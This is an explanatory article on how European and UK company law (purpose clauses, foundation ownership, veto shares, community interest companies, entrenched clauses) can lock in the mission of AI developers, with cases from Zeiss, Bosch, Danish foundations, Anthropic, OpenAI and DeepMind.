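# Legal forms for mission-driven AI developers in European company law

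## What a company's purpose clause does and how it can be locked

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to serve an aim beyond profit, usually some version of the benefit of humanity. The promise is easy to keep while the founders own and run the company. It becomes harder to keep once outside investors hold most of the shares, the founders leave, or a larger company offers to buy the business. European company law has several devices that can bind later owners and managers to such a promise, each of which changes only part of the ordinary company. They range from foundations, which have owned businesses for more than a century, to company statuses that parliaments created in the past decade.

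### Shareholders, directors and the charter

A company is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it carries on when the people behind it change. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find four more features that business companies share in practically every market economy. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, they can sell those shares, they leave management to a board, and the people who put in the capital own the company, which gives them both the votes and the profits. Most attempts to protect a mission work by separating the votes from the profits.

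The board of directors sets the company's strategy and budget, chooses its chief executive and, in an AI company, decides whether to release a new model. Shareholders make only a few fundamental decisions. They elect the directors and can usually dismiss them, a power that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, recommends in its principles of corporate governance. They vote on changes to the charter, the company's founding document (articles of association in Britain, *statuts* in France, *Satzung* in Germany, *statuto* in Italy). Each shareholder also decides whether to accept an offer for their own shares.

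British directors must act in accordance with the company's charter, according to *What are the main duties of a director?*, a guide by the law firm Ashfords. They owe their duties to the company itself, not to the shareholders who elect them, so the company can sue a director who breaks one, as Southgate explains in *Company law and corporate governance*. In practice, the current board or a liquidator usually brings the claim for the company, though shareholders can sue on its behalf in limited cases. A member of the public whom the company has harmed may have other claims against it but cannot enforce the directors' duties.

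UK law ties a company's success to its shareholders' interests. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors must do what they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", and the members of most companies are their shareholders. Directors must also have regard to employees, suppliers, the community, the environment and the long term. The government's notes to the Act call this "enlightened shareholder value" and leave it to directors, rather than courts, to judge what success consists of. A director who closes a polluting plant because the closure will pay off in twenty years therefore takes little legal risk, but one who closes it at the shareholders' permanent expense needs a further provision in the charter to support the decision.

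### Object and purpose

A purpose clause is a provision of a company's charter that sets out what, or whom, the company is meant to benefit. People often confuse it with the object, which is the business the company carries on. For example, "developing and selling software" is an object, and it leaves open whether the software is supposed to enrich the owners, help hospitals or do both.

A company's objects clause matters less than it used to, at least in Britain. Every company once had to state its objects, but according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, a company can now do any lawful business unless its charter restricts it. An objects clause can still serve a mission by prohibiting certain activities, such as weapons work. However, it cannot determine whom the directors should favour when two lawful courses of action benefit different people.

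A purpose clause can change the duties of a British company's directors. If the company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, section 172 replaces the duty to promote that benefit, to that extent, with a duty to achieve those purposes. Any company can adopt such a clause, and according to the government's notes, "unselfish" objectives may prevail over the members' "selfish" interests. The rule is harder to apply when a company exists partly for its shareholders and partly for humanity, as an investor-funded AI developer will. Under the notes, each director judges in good faith how far the second aim displaces the first, so two honest boards with the same clause could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

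The wording of a purpose clause can make it easier to tell whether directors have kept to it. In *Mission*, Tchotourian, Morteo and Ben Messaoud (2023) distinguish a company's *raison d'être*, a statement of why it exists that serves as a sort of compass, from a mission, which they tie to commitments and to a contribution measurable in actions. "To benefit humanity through AI" is closer to a *raison d'être*. A clause requiring an outside safety assessment before every major release would be closer to a mission in their sense, and compliance would be far easier to check.

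### Why a stated mission gives way

Many companies never write their mission into their charter. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the words had no legal force (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

When Twitter was sold to Elon Musk in 2022, its directors neither sought promises from him on behalf of the staff nor took any step to preserve the company's professed mission, according to Tchotourian and colleagues, who draw on research into the deal. Within days of the takeover, more than half the employees lost their jobs. They conclude that a mission without legal form is a public relations tool. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay a less cynical explanation, that even directors who thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum would have breached their duties by refusing so high a price.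 On either account, the mission did not affect the outcome. Twitter was a US company, and European boards work under different takeover rules, but in Europe too a bidder who wins over enough shareholders gets control.

Suppose, then, that the founders do put the mission in the charter. Shareholders still have three ways round it.

Shareholders can amend the charter. In Britain they can normally change a purpose clause, like the rest of the articles, by special resolution, which needs three quarters of the votes. The formalities are light. A company that changes its objects clause has to send a form, the resolution and the new articles to the companies registry within 15 days, according to 1st Formations, an agency that sets up companies.

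Shareholders can also leave the clause unchanged and replace the directors. Because the law relies heavily on directors' good-faith judgement, a new board can give the same clause a different weight, and an outsider would struggle to prove bad faith.

Shareholders can also sell all their shares to a buyer, who can then change both the purpose clause and the board. None of this requires anyone to behave badly, since transferable shares and elected boards are part of what makes companies useful to investors.

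### Locks on votes, ownership and assets

A mission lock is any legal arrangement that makes a company's purpose hard for later shareholders or managers to change or ignore. There are roughly three kinds, and a company can combine them.

A lock on votes takes certain decisions away from the investors and gives them to someone who does not profit from the result. The lightest version is a veto share, a small holding whose only important right is to block a sale or a change to protected parts of the charter. A heavier version lets an outside body choose directors, as at Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects and removes a group of directors who form a majority of the board. A separate founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, also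 without any right to profits. Ortutay reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, while the holder of the seventh seat needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The trust's majority therefore depends on a director it cannot install alone.

A lock on ownership prevents the controlling position from being sold. In a foundation-owned company, the controlling owner is a foundation with a fixed purpose and no owners, so nobody can sell it to a bidder. Steward ownership has a similar effect but gives control to people. Sanders and Neitzel (2025), in *Steward Ownership*, describe stewards as people who hold the ultimate power over a business, ideally work in it, and cannot take its profits. They say nobody should be able to buy or inherit a steward's position. Current stewards choose their successors for ability and shared values, so control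 does not go to the highest bidder, who might try to recover the price from the company.

An asset lock bars members from taking the company's profits or assets, either entirely or above a cap. This gives them less reason to abandon the mission for financial gain. The lock must also apply when the company closes, because otherwise members could wind it up and share out what is left. Under the German draft law that Sanders and Neitzel helped to write, members may earn a normal market salary but receive no profits, and on liquidation the proceeds go to another company of the same kind or to a charitable foundation. Sanders and Neitzel think "asset lock" is a misleading name, since the company remains free to sell and exchange its assets and to make as much profit as it can. They suggest that "distribution constraint" may be more precise.

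An asset lock does not give a company a mission. Sanders and Neitzel state that steward-owned businesses need not pursue a charitable or beneficial aim. A company with an asset lock may have no purpose beyond staying in business, and a purpose clause can state a mission without any asset lock. Investors can also put pressure on a company however its votes are allocated. A company that will need more money next year has to keep investors willing to supply it, and Sanders and Neitzel warn that even shareholders without votes may have considerable influence in practice.

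### Five questions to put to any legal form

The strength of a commitment under a given legal form depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What may the charter say? Some laws accept almost any lawful purpose. Others prescribe the kind of benefit, or require the company to name specific goals.
2. What must the directors do? A law may permit them to weigh the purpose against profit, oblige them to weigh it, or oblige them to pursue it. The first gives willing directors a defence and asks nothing of unwilling ones.
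3. Who checks? The answer may be a regulator, an auditor, a committee inside the company, or nobody except the directors who write the annual report.
4. Who can go to court? Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim standing. A duty to the public is weak if only shareholders have standing to enforce it, since they are the people most likely to gain from a breach.
5. How can the commitment end? What matters here is the size of the majority, whether anyone outside the shareholder body must agree, and whether the company can escape by merging, moving abroad or dissolving.

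A purpose lock that nobody can change also preserves any drafting mistakes. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which describes the trust's original design, calls the arrangement an experiment and says few people get such a thing right the first time. The company therefore let stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed, and the required majority rose as the trust's powers grew.

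### Legal forms and private certificates

B Corp certification does not by itself lock a company's purpose. B Lab, a nonprofit, awards the certificate to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Certified companies are easily confused with benefit corporations, which are US for-profit companies whose directors must by statute weigh a public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. A company that loses its B Corp certificate loses the right to use a logo, but its directors' legal duties do not change. B Lab does generally ask companies to write a commitment to interests other than shareholders' into their charters. Such a commitment binds the company because it is in the charter, and shareholders can usually reverse it by the ordinary vote for charter amendments.

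Tchotourian and colleagues describe a middle route in which a state lets a public authority certify companies that meet set conditions, instead of creating a separate company form. They cite the view that a certificate can arguably achieve whatever a legal form can. That is plausible when a statute backs the certificate and attaches duties to it, but it is hard to see how it could hold for a private label, which rests on a contract with its issuer.

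### Why AI developers look for locks

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised about $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 it estimated that its goal would cost around $10 billion, so it set up a business arm that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2024) said that it would need still more, and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". That is, they wanted something close to ordinary shares, which carry powers that make a mission easy to undo. OpenAI later said that its nonprofit would keep control of the restructured company and hold a stake worth more than $100 billion.

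Anthropic's first reason for a lock is that the general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, cannot bargain with a company over the harm its business does to them. Anthropic expects AI's effects on the public to be unusually large, from national security risks to economic disruption. The trust is meant for rare decisions with extreme stakes, such as whether to test a future model carefully for catastrophic risks or hurry to be first to market, and Anthropic does not claim that profit and public benefit conflict every day. The company also thought that benefit corporation status alone was too weak, because it allows directors to consider the public without making them answerable to it.

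The commercial pressure is real. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible" (Fortune, 2026). Nine months later the company raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Both developers are describing their own arrangements, and a reassuring structure helps to win customers and staff, so their statements are better evidence that the problem exists than that either company has solved it.

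### National laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Delaware law. A developer in Europe faces a choice among national laws. The European Union has harmonised parts of company law, such as what companies must publish and how they merge across borders, but each member state still decides which company forms exist, what their charters may contain and who has standing to sue. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), the leading international standard, is non-binding and leaves each country to apply it within its own legal setting. The European Commission proposed a common company form, EU Inc., in March 2026. The United Kingdom and Switzerland are outside the EU and make their own company law, so a way of locking a purpose clause that works in the UK may have no equivalent in France or Switzerland.

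## Companies owned by foundations, from 1889

The oldest way to lock in a company's purpose in Europe is for the founder to give the shares to a foundation. This requires no special company form. A foundation has no owners, so no bidder can buy it. The company's future then depends on the foundation's charter and on who can enforce or change it.

### Zeiss

The physicist Ernst Abbe was a partner in Carl Zeiss, a microscope maker in the German town of Jena, and a co-founder of the glassworks that became Schott. He first planned to give his shares to the University of Jena, but legal obstacles prevented this, according to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's timeline (*Stiftung* is German for foundation). In May 1889 he set up the foundation instead, and two years later he gave it his shares in both companies. Its *Statute* lists his aims: to keep the companies going, provide for their employees, and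 pay for scientific research out of the profits.

The foundation now owns all of Carl Zeiss AG and SCHOTT AG. Its current statutes (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung 2021, English edition) forbid it to sell the shares or let anyone else buy a stake in either company, with two exceptions. It may sell if a company's survival is at stake and every member of the foundation's administration and shareholder council agrees. It must dissolve and sell its shares if neither company can continue its business. The word "inalienable" in the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *The Foundation* is therefore slightly too strong.

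The statutes also limit the dividends the foundation can take from each company, based on the company's equity ratio, the share of its assets not financed by debt. At a ratio of 20% or less, the company pays no dividend. Above 40%, it pays between 5% and 14% of the year's net income, so at least 86% stays in the business.

The administration may amend a provision of the statutes only if keeping it has become impossible or unfeasible, or would obviously conflict with the founder's intentions, and the state's foundation authority has to approve. The administration must then announce the change to the workforce, and any employee can challenge it in court within twelve months. So can Abbe's descendants living in Germany, down to the third generation. These are unusually broad rights to sue. Nobody may alter the foundation's purposes, which include continuing to run both companies, or the amendment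 rules themselves. The ban on selling shares is not protected in this way.

The foundation's main weakness has been its exposure to the state. After the Nazis took power in 1933, the authorities forced through new statutes that no longer protected employees from discrimination based on origin, religion or party membership. Company managers and Abbe's daughter, Grete Unrein, resisted, and the dispute led to a lawsuit against the regional interior minister. The old statutes returned only in November 1945. Three years later the companies in Jena became state property, and the foundation had to start again in West Germany. A charter offers little protection against a government willing to rewrite it or seize the shares. The foundation's administration still consists of two politicians, the ministers responsible for universities in Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia. They appoint the three-member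 shareholder council, which votes the foundation's shares.

By 2000 the foundation had the opposite problem, a structure too rigid for its companies. Zeiss and Schott were still legally part of the foundation and guaranteed each other's debts, so trouble at one could bring down the other. Management and employee representatives disagreed about how far the statutes could change and went to court. The Stuttgart Higher Regional Court confirmed that the foundation could adapt the statutes within the limits they set. Both businesses became separate stock companies in 2004, after a reform that took about four years.

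### Bosch and the gGmbH

Robert Bosch GmbH, the engineering group, separates ownership of its capital from voting rights. Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, holds about 94% of the capital, according to Bosch's *Corporate profile 2026* (2026). Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a limited partnership, has about 93% of the votes but owns only 0.01% of the capital. The founder's descendants have the other 7% of the votes. They gave up nearly all their remaining capital and kept 0.001%, under a plan set out in Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020).

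The charity handed over its votes because it does not engage in business, as Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains. It receives dividends and gave away €195 million in 2025, mostly for health. The Industrietreuhand's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence, as Robert Bosch's will required.

This arrangement has protected Bosch's independence for decades by keeping the company out of reach of any bidder. However, Bosch states that the charity has no influence on the group's strategy, so the charity's purpose does not govern what the factories make. If an AI developer copied the structure and wrote its safety commitments into the charity's charter, they would not bind decisions about releasing models. The developer would have to write them into the charter of the body that holds the voting rights.

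Robert Bosch Stiftung is legally a GmbH, the ordinary German private limited company, with a charitable purpose, although "Stiftung" means foundation. Such a company can call itself a gGmbH (the "g" stands for *gemeinnützig*, or public-benefit). It has shareholders like any other GmbH, and its asset lock comes from tax law. Under section 55 of Germany's Fiscal Code, shareholders may not receive any of the profit. If they leave or the company closes, they get back at most their paid-in capital and the value of any assets they contributed. Everything else must go to tax-privileged purposes, and the company must generally spend its income within a couple of years.

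Shareholders can still vote to remove the lock. If they do, the tax office can collect the tax the company would otherwise have owed for the past ten years. That may ruin a small research charity, but a rich buyer could treat it as part of the price. A gGmbH cannot offer investors a return, so it works better at the top of a group, where Bosch uses it, than as a business that has to sell shares.

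### The Danish enterprise foundation, step by step

Most European countries apply general foundation law to foundations that own businesses. Denmark has a separate statute, the Enterprise Foundation Act, and foundations control some of the country's largest companies, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024* (Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen, 2024) describes how the law works.

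The founder must first make an irrevocable gift worth at least 300,000 kroner (about €40,000). If the gift consists of shares or other property, an outside auditor has to value it. The founder also writes the foundation's charter, which must specify one or more purposes. The Danish Business Authority checks that the charter is lawful and registers the foundation, which makes it a legal person. After that, the founder has no right to take the gift back and cannot reserve a veto over later changes to the purpose.

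A board of at least three people runs the foundation. The founder and the founder's family may sit on it but may not form a majority. The charter sets out how members are appointed, and in most enterprise foundations the sitting members choose the new ones, according to the European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a set of draft rules that national parliaments can adopt or adapt. The board may act only in the foundation's interest and in line with its charter.

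The board must apply to the authority to change the foundation's purpose. The statute does not set a test for approving the change. Most scholars think the board must show that the old purpose has become impossible to fulfil or seriously inappropriate, while others would accept any good reason. The authority must also approve decisions that could endanger the foundation or lead it to breach its charter, and it can remove board members who break the rules. In very special circumstances, the state may amend the charter without the board's consent. If the foundation closes, its remaining assets go to its purpose or to the nearest one available.

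Few people outside the foundation can take it to court. The board, the authority, the founder and anyone to whom the charter gives a special interest have standing to claim damages on its behalf. The foundation's intended beneficiaries normally have no standing, but they can complain to the authority, which may or may not act.

How well foundation ownership protects a company's mission depends on what the founder writes into the foundation's charter. The European Law Institute distinguishes foundations whose charter requires them to control a particular business from those that exist to make grants and happen to own one. A grant-making foundation can sell its company to the highest bidder without changing its purpose, and may have good reason to, since the proceeds would pay for more grants. A foundation with a duty to keep the company needs compelling reasons to sell. With either kind, the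 company can change its own purpose as long as the change fits the foundation's charter. A founder who wants to protect the mission therefore has to put both the duty to keep the company and the mission in the charter.

Founders elsewhere have different options. At least 15 of the 23 jurisdictions that the European Law Institute surveyed let a foundation control a business through shares. France, Spain and Portugal require a public-benefit purpose, but they seem to allow a separate clause that obliges the foundation to keep a particular company. Austria lets founders reserve the right to revoke the whole gift, which makes the gift easier to consider but gives much weaker protection to anyone relying on the lock.

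### Dutch certificates

In the Netherlands a founder can separate votes from profits by using a foundation, or *stichting*, to hold a company's shares. The shareholders transfer their shares to the stichting, which issues them a certificate for each one. The stichting keeps the votes and passes dividends on to the certificate holders. Investors can sell their certificates, but even someone who bought all of them would get no votes.

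Dutch family firms and listed companies have long used certificates to concentrate control or fend off takeovers, so the structure alone does not protect a mission. The stichting's charter has to instruct its board to vote for the mission even when the certificate holders would prefer a sale. The terms of the certificates also matter, because they may allow holders to exchange them for voting shares.

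The state plays a smaller part in the Netherlands than in Denmark. The Dutch Civil Code lets a stichting's board change the charter only if the charter allows it, and otherwise leaves changes to a court. The European Law Institute points out that if the founder has reserved a power to change the purpose, using it doesn't require the state's approval. Removing a board member requires a court decision, which the public prosecutor or an interested party can seek. A Dutch founder can make the purpose nearly as hard to change as a Danish foundation's, or leave it easy to change, and outsiders have to read the charter to find out which.

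### A veto share and a buyer

A founder who cannot or will not give away the company can instead give someone else a veto. The law firm Noerr's *Steward-ownership and ownership structures* (2026) describes how this works in a GmbH, whose shareholders have wide freedom in writing the charter. They cannot make a lock in the charter permanent under GmbH law alone, because they could later agree to remove it. But they can give a special voting right to a holder that is likely to oppose removing the lock, such as a foundation.

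Take an imaginary software company with three classes of share.

| Holder | Votes | Profits | Special right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 1% | None | Veto over a sale and over changes to protected clauses |
| Staff | 99% | None | None |
| Investors | None | All dividends | None |

The staff elect the directors and run the company, and the charter bars them from selling their shares for more than they paid. The charter's purpose clause commits the company to protecting users' privacy. Under the present policy, investors expect dividends worth €200 million in today's money. A buyer who could sell the users' data values the company at €300 million.

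The buyer could first offer the investors €210 million, which they are free to accept. The buyer would then receive every dividend but have no votes, and the privacy policy would stay the same. This is a poor deal for a buyer who needed control to make the purchase profitable.

The buyer then turns to the staff, who hold 99% of the votes. They cannot profit from the shares, but the buyer might tempt some of them by promising large salaries. If the foundation refuses consent to the transfer, the staff cannot simply vote to delete its veto, because the veto is itself a protected clause and deleting it also requires the foundation's consent. In an ordinary company, their 99% would be far more than the three quarters needed. An ordinary shareholder with 1% and no veto would lose every one of these votes. Because the foundation has a veto, the size of its holding is almost irrelevant, and 0.1%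 would work as well.

The buyer could also buy the software, the brand and the customer contracts from the company instead of buying its shares. The directors could sign such a contract, and the company would then pay the €300 million to the investors as dividends. A veto that covers only share sales would not protect the mission from this, so a careful drafter will extend it to sales of the main assets, mergers, changes of legal form and winding up.

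Because of the veto, investors will never receive the extra €100 million that a buyer would pay for control, and if they understand the charter they will pay less for their shares at the outset. The veto also only allows the foundation to block decisions. If the staff lose interest in privacy and begin to sell data themselves, without changing the charter, the foundation has no decision to block. It would need another right, perhaps to appoint a director or to go to court over the purpose clause. Nor does the veto help much in insolvency, where the administrator sells the business to pay the creditors.

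Finally, the foundation may consent to a proposal it could veto. A foundation is usually a safer veto holder than a person, who may change their mind or die, but its charter should state when it may consent. Otherwise the company has only replaced one group's judgement with another's.

### Evidence from Denmark

Standard economic theory predicts that foundation ownership works badly. Nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company does well, and a foundation with most of its money in one company takes a risk that an ordinary investor would spread. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) checked the prediction against the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. The foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those with personal owners or widely scattered shareholders.

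*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018) addresses a question closer to the subject of mission locks, whether foundation ownership makes companies plan for the long term. It compares Danish foundation-owned companies with companies under other kinds of ownership, and reports that the foundations kept their companies for longer, replaced managers less often and relied less on debt. Their companies also scored higher on an index of long-termism that covers finance and investment. The same researchers have also found that foundation-owned companies have higher survival rates.

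Some of these findings are less impressive than they sound. A foundation whose charter forbids a sale is obviously a stable owner. Lower manager turnover could reflect patience or a failure to remove bad managers. Low debt makes a company safer, but it may also reflect a board that passes up good investments.

Selection is the larger difficulty, because founders do not give their companies to foundations at random. They often do so when a company is mature and successful, and a founder willing to give away a fortune may have run the business unusually well or with unusual care for its staff. Such a company might have outlived its rivals under any owner. Thomsen's 1996 sample also leaves out companies that shrank or failed early, since they would not be among the 300 largest. This affects every type of owner, though not necessarily to the same degree. Comparing companies of similar size and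 industry helps with some of these problems but cannot account for the founder's character. The ideal test would assign half of a group of similar companies to foundations at random, but founders are unlikely to agree to that.

*Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), a correction to the 2018 study, disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk and Lundbeck foundations, had helped to pay for the research project, which the original acknowledgements had left out. Thomsen also co-wrote the European Law Institute's model law, which received money from several of the same foundations. This does not show that the results are wrong, but it would be reassuring if a team without such ties found the same.

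The Danish record is fairly good evidence that a company can compete for decades without an owner who profits from it. It is much weaker evidence that foundations keep companies to a mission, because profit, debt and survival do not measure that. For example, a brewery's long survival does not show whether its foundation would have blocked a profitable but harmful product.

### Who watches the board?

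A foundation's board has no shareholders above it, and if its members choose their own successors, a bad board can keep appointing people like themselves. The European Law Institute accepts that this is a serious concern and recommends regular evaluation of board members, published accounts, and limited overlap between the boards of the foundation and the company, so that the foundation's directors are not supervising themselves. Denmark already has similar recommendations. According to the law firm HjulmandKaptain's guide, *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, a foundation may depart from them if it explains why, and the Business Authority may ask questions when the explanation is poor.

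The Danish authority also has more extensive powers than most supervisors, though it uses them sparingly. It supervises only the legality of a board's decisions, so it can step in if a board pays money to someone outside the purpose, but normally not if the board makes a foolish business decision. The wording of the purpose therefore matters here too. The authority could enforce a required safety test before each product launch, but it could do little with a general promise to benefit humanity.

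Giving outsiders more power over the board may not be an improvement. The European Law Institute warns that outside groups with control rights may use the foundation for their own interests, and that an authority with excessive powers exposes the foundation to political capture. Zeiss in 1933 is an extreme case of political capture. The Zeiss rule on employees' lawsuits seems a better model, because it lets many people defend the charter in court without letting any of them rewrite it.

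### Raising money

The objection about capital is harder to answer. Noerr expects equity investors to see little reason to invest in a company with an asset lock, which may leave it dependent on loans at comparatively high interest. The usual reply is that only the controlling owner must forgo profit. A foundation can keep shares with many votes while the company sells shares with few votes to the public. The European Law Institute calls such dual-class shares crucial to the success of foundation-owned companies.

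A foundation can hold a majority of the votes with less than a tenth of the shares if its shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If it owns a fraction *a* of all the shares, it has 10*a* / (10*a* + 1 − *a*) of the votes, which exceeds one half once *a* is more than 1/11, or about 9.1%. A company worth €1 billion, wholly owned by its foundation, could issue nine new one-vote shares for each existing share. At a constant share price it would raise €9 billion, and the foundation would still have 52.6% of the votes.

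In practice the share price would fall if investors doubted that the foundation would look after their money. A company that repeatedly needs such sums will also reach the 9.1% floor, and then it must forgo the money, give up the foundation's majority, or issue non-voting shares. OpenAI's complaint that large investors want conventional equity applies fully here. Bosch and Zeiss largely avoided the problem by funding their growth from retained profits over many decades, which an AI developer buying computing power today can hardly do.

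Abbe could give away his shares because he still owned them. A founder who has already sold most of a young company to venture capital funds has little left to donate, and the investors have no reason to donate theirs. Even a founder who still owns the whole company has to give up the family's fortune along with control, which the European Law Institute regards as the main reason enterprise foundations are rare. A founder gives up far less by putting a veto share in the charter before the first investor arrives. Technology companies such as Ecosia have taken that route, while campaigners in Germany and the Netherlands want a company form with the lock built in.

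## English company law and DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google, 2005 to 2021

Since 2005, founders in Britain have been able to set up a community interest company, which has a built-in asset lock. They can also form a company without shares, or write a purpose into the charter of an ordinary company and make that clause hard to amend. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent about six years trying to obtain this kind of protection. Because its founders had already sold their shares, every version of their plan needed Google's agreement.

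### The community interest company

A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company that must benefit a community. It can trade, borrow and pay its directors like other companies, but its activities must pass a community interest test, an asset lock restricts how it can distribute its assets, and it must report to a regulator for CICs.

The community interest test is easy to pass. A reasonable person must be able to think that the company's activities benefit the community, and the company must meet this standard for as long as it exists. The regulator's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* defines a community broadly. It can be the whole population or a group with something in common, in the UK or abroad, but not "my family" or the regular drinkers of one brand of beer. An AI developer that wants to benefit humanity could probably pass, but it would have to be careful about lobbying,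 because the law excludes a wide range of political activities from community benefit.

The asset lock is stricter. A CIC may sell an asset for its full market value, use it for the community, or give it to another asset-locked body, such as a charity or a second CIC. It needs the regulator's consent for such a gift if its charter does not name the recipient. It cannot give anything to its directors or shareholders, and paying directors more than their work is worth may count as a breach.

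Founders who want private investors can choose a version of the form that pays investors dividends, up to a total of 35% of the company's profits. The company may buy back its shares only for no more than investors originally paid. If it closes, investors get back their original capital and any unpaid dividend.

Suppose investors put £100 million into an AI developer that is a CIC, and one year it makes a profit of £1 billion. They can receive at most £350 million of it. If the company later closes with £5 billion left after paying its debts, they get their £100 million back and the other £4.9 billion goes to an asset-locked body. A third of a large profit is a decent return, but venture capital funds usually expect to make their money by selling shares that have risen in value, and a buyer of CIC shares would pay only for the capped dividends. Lenders face fewer limits, because a CIC can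 pay normal commercial interest and only interest that depends on the company's performance is capped, at 20% a year.

A CIC can never become an ordinary company. Its members can dissolve it or convert it into a charity, but no majority can choose anything else. This makes its lock firmer than that of the German gGmbH, whose shareholders can remove the lock if they pay the back taxes.

The asset lock protects the company's assets better than it protects a particular mission. A CIC founded to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour could switch to rushing a chatbot to market and still pass the community interest test if a reasonable person might think the chatbot useful to the public. Founders who want to protect a specific mission have to write it into the charter.

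### A regulator with little money

A CIC's directors must file an annual report on what they did for the community, how they consulted the people affected, what they earned and which assets the company transferred below market value. The regulator can investigate complaints, refer a company to other enforcement agencies and decide that it no longer qualifies as a CIC.

The regulator rarely uses these powers. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, reports that the regulator's office received 36 complaints in the financial year 2024–25 and, as in previous years, opened no formal investigation. Nine people support the regulator, who has another full-time job. The office had an income of £474,000, roughly £13 for each of the 37,000 or so CICs on the register, compared with about £220 per charity for the Charity Commission, which oversees charities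 in England and Wales.

Preston thinks the regulator is more likely to receive few complaints because the public has not heard of it than because few CICs misbehave. Preston points out that the Fundraising Regulator, a separate body with a narrower remit, received 73 complaints about CICs in a similar period. The article is an opinion piece, but this comparison is good evidence for its explanation.

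The register is still growing and held more than 42,000 companies in February 2026 (Cabinet Office, 2026). That month, the chief executive of Companies House, the UK companies registry, also became the regulator (*Andy King appointed as Regulator of Community Interest Companies*, 2026). The minister Madders (2025) had already announced, in a parliamentary answer titled *Companies House*, that the government intended to integrate the regulator's functions fully into the registry.

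An office of this size can check whether a dividend exceeds 35% of profits, but it seems unlikely to be able to judge whether a new AI model is safe enough to release, or to withstand legal pressure from a company worth billions. An AI developer that became a CIC would have a strong asset lock, but its mission would currently be supervised very lightly.

### Companies without shares

A company limited by guarantee has members but no shareholders. Each member promises to contribute a fixed sum, usually £1, if the company fails. The *Companies Act 2006* does not allow such a company to have share capital, and the same rule has applied in Great Britain since 1980. Nobody can therefore gain control of the company by buying shares.

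Control belongs to the members instead. They vote on changes to the charter, so the rules on who can become a member are important. The law requires a 75% majority, so in a company with six members, it normally takes five to rewrite the company's purpose. A founder might choose scientists, charities or public figures as members, but if the charter lets the directors admit new ones, a future board could fill the membership with its allies.

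Non-profit organisations have traditionally used the guarantee form. The form itself does not set a purpose or lock any assets, so they add a purpose clause and a ban on distributions to their charters. They can also register as a charity or a CIC. A guarantee company that registers as neither has no regulator to check whether it keeps to its purpose.

It also cannot sell equity to investors, though it can accept gifts, borrow or charge customers for its work. These sources can be enough for a research institute. A company that needs billions for computing power would have to find donors or customers able to provide that much, and they might then have more influence than the charter gives them.

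A company with shares cannot convert into a company limited by guarantee. Owners who want that form have to set up a new company and transfer the business to it. This restriction mattered a good deal for DeepMind.

### Section 172 when there is one shareholder

Section 172 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its "members as a whole". In a company with thousands of shareholders, the members want different things, which gives the directors considerable discretion. A wholly owned subsidiary's only member is its parent, so its directors have less discretion.

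The subsidiary's directors must still have regard to employees, customers, the community and the environment. The government's notes to the *Companies Act 2006* say that lip service will not be enough, but they add that a director who acts in good faith cannot be liable for a failure of process that would not have changed the decision. A director of an AI subsidiary who forgot to consider the public could therefore argue that the parent's interests would have led to the same decision. A claim is also unlikely to be brought, because the right to sue belongs to the company, which the parent controls.

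If a company has a purpose clause, section 172(2) puts the stated purpose ahead of the members' benefit. A clause committing DeepMind to the safe development of AI for humanity would have given its directors a legal reason to refuse an instruction from Google. The one exception, which applies to every company, is insolvency. The directors' duties to creditors then come before their duty to the company's purpose, so they cannot use its mission to justify spending money it owes to others.

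The Better Business Act campaign, which began in 2021, wants Parliament to require every company's directors to advance the interests of society and the environment alongside those of shareholders. Parliament has not adopted the proposal. Shareholders who agree with the campaign can already write such a duty into their company's charter, so the law would matter most for companies whose shareholders disagree. Those shareholders would keep their voting rights, so a parent company could still replace a subsidiary's directors if it disliked their view of society's interests.

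### Entrenched clauses

Section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets a company entrench particular provisions of its charter by setting stricter conditions for changing them than the usual special resolution of 75%. The charter could require 95% of the votes to change the purpose clause. It could also require the consent of a certain class of shareholders or of a third party, two examples from *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, a guide by the law firm Myerson.

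The company must tell the registrar that its charter contains such a provision. Whenever it sends in an amendment to the charter, it must also certify that it followed the rules. The registrar may accept the certificate without checking it, so anyone who thinks the company broke the rules will probably have to go to court.

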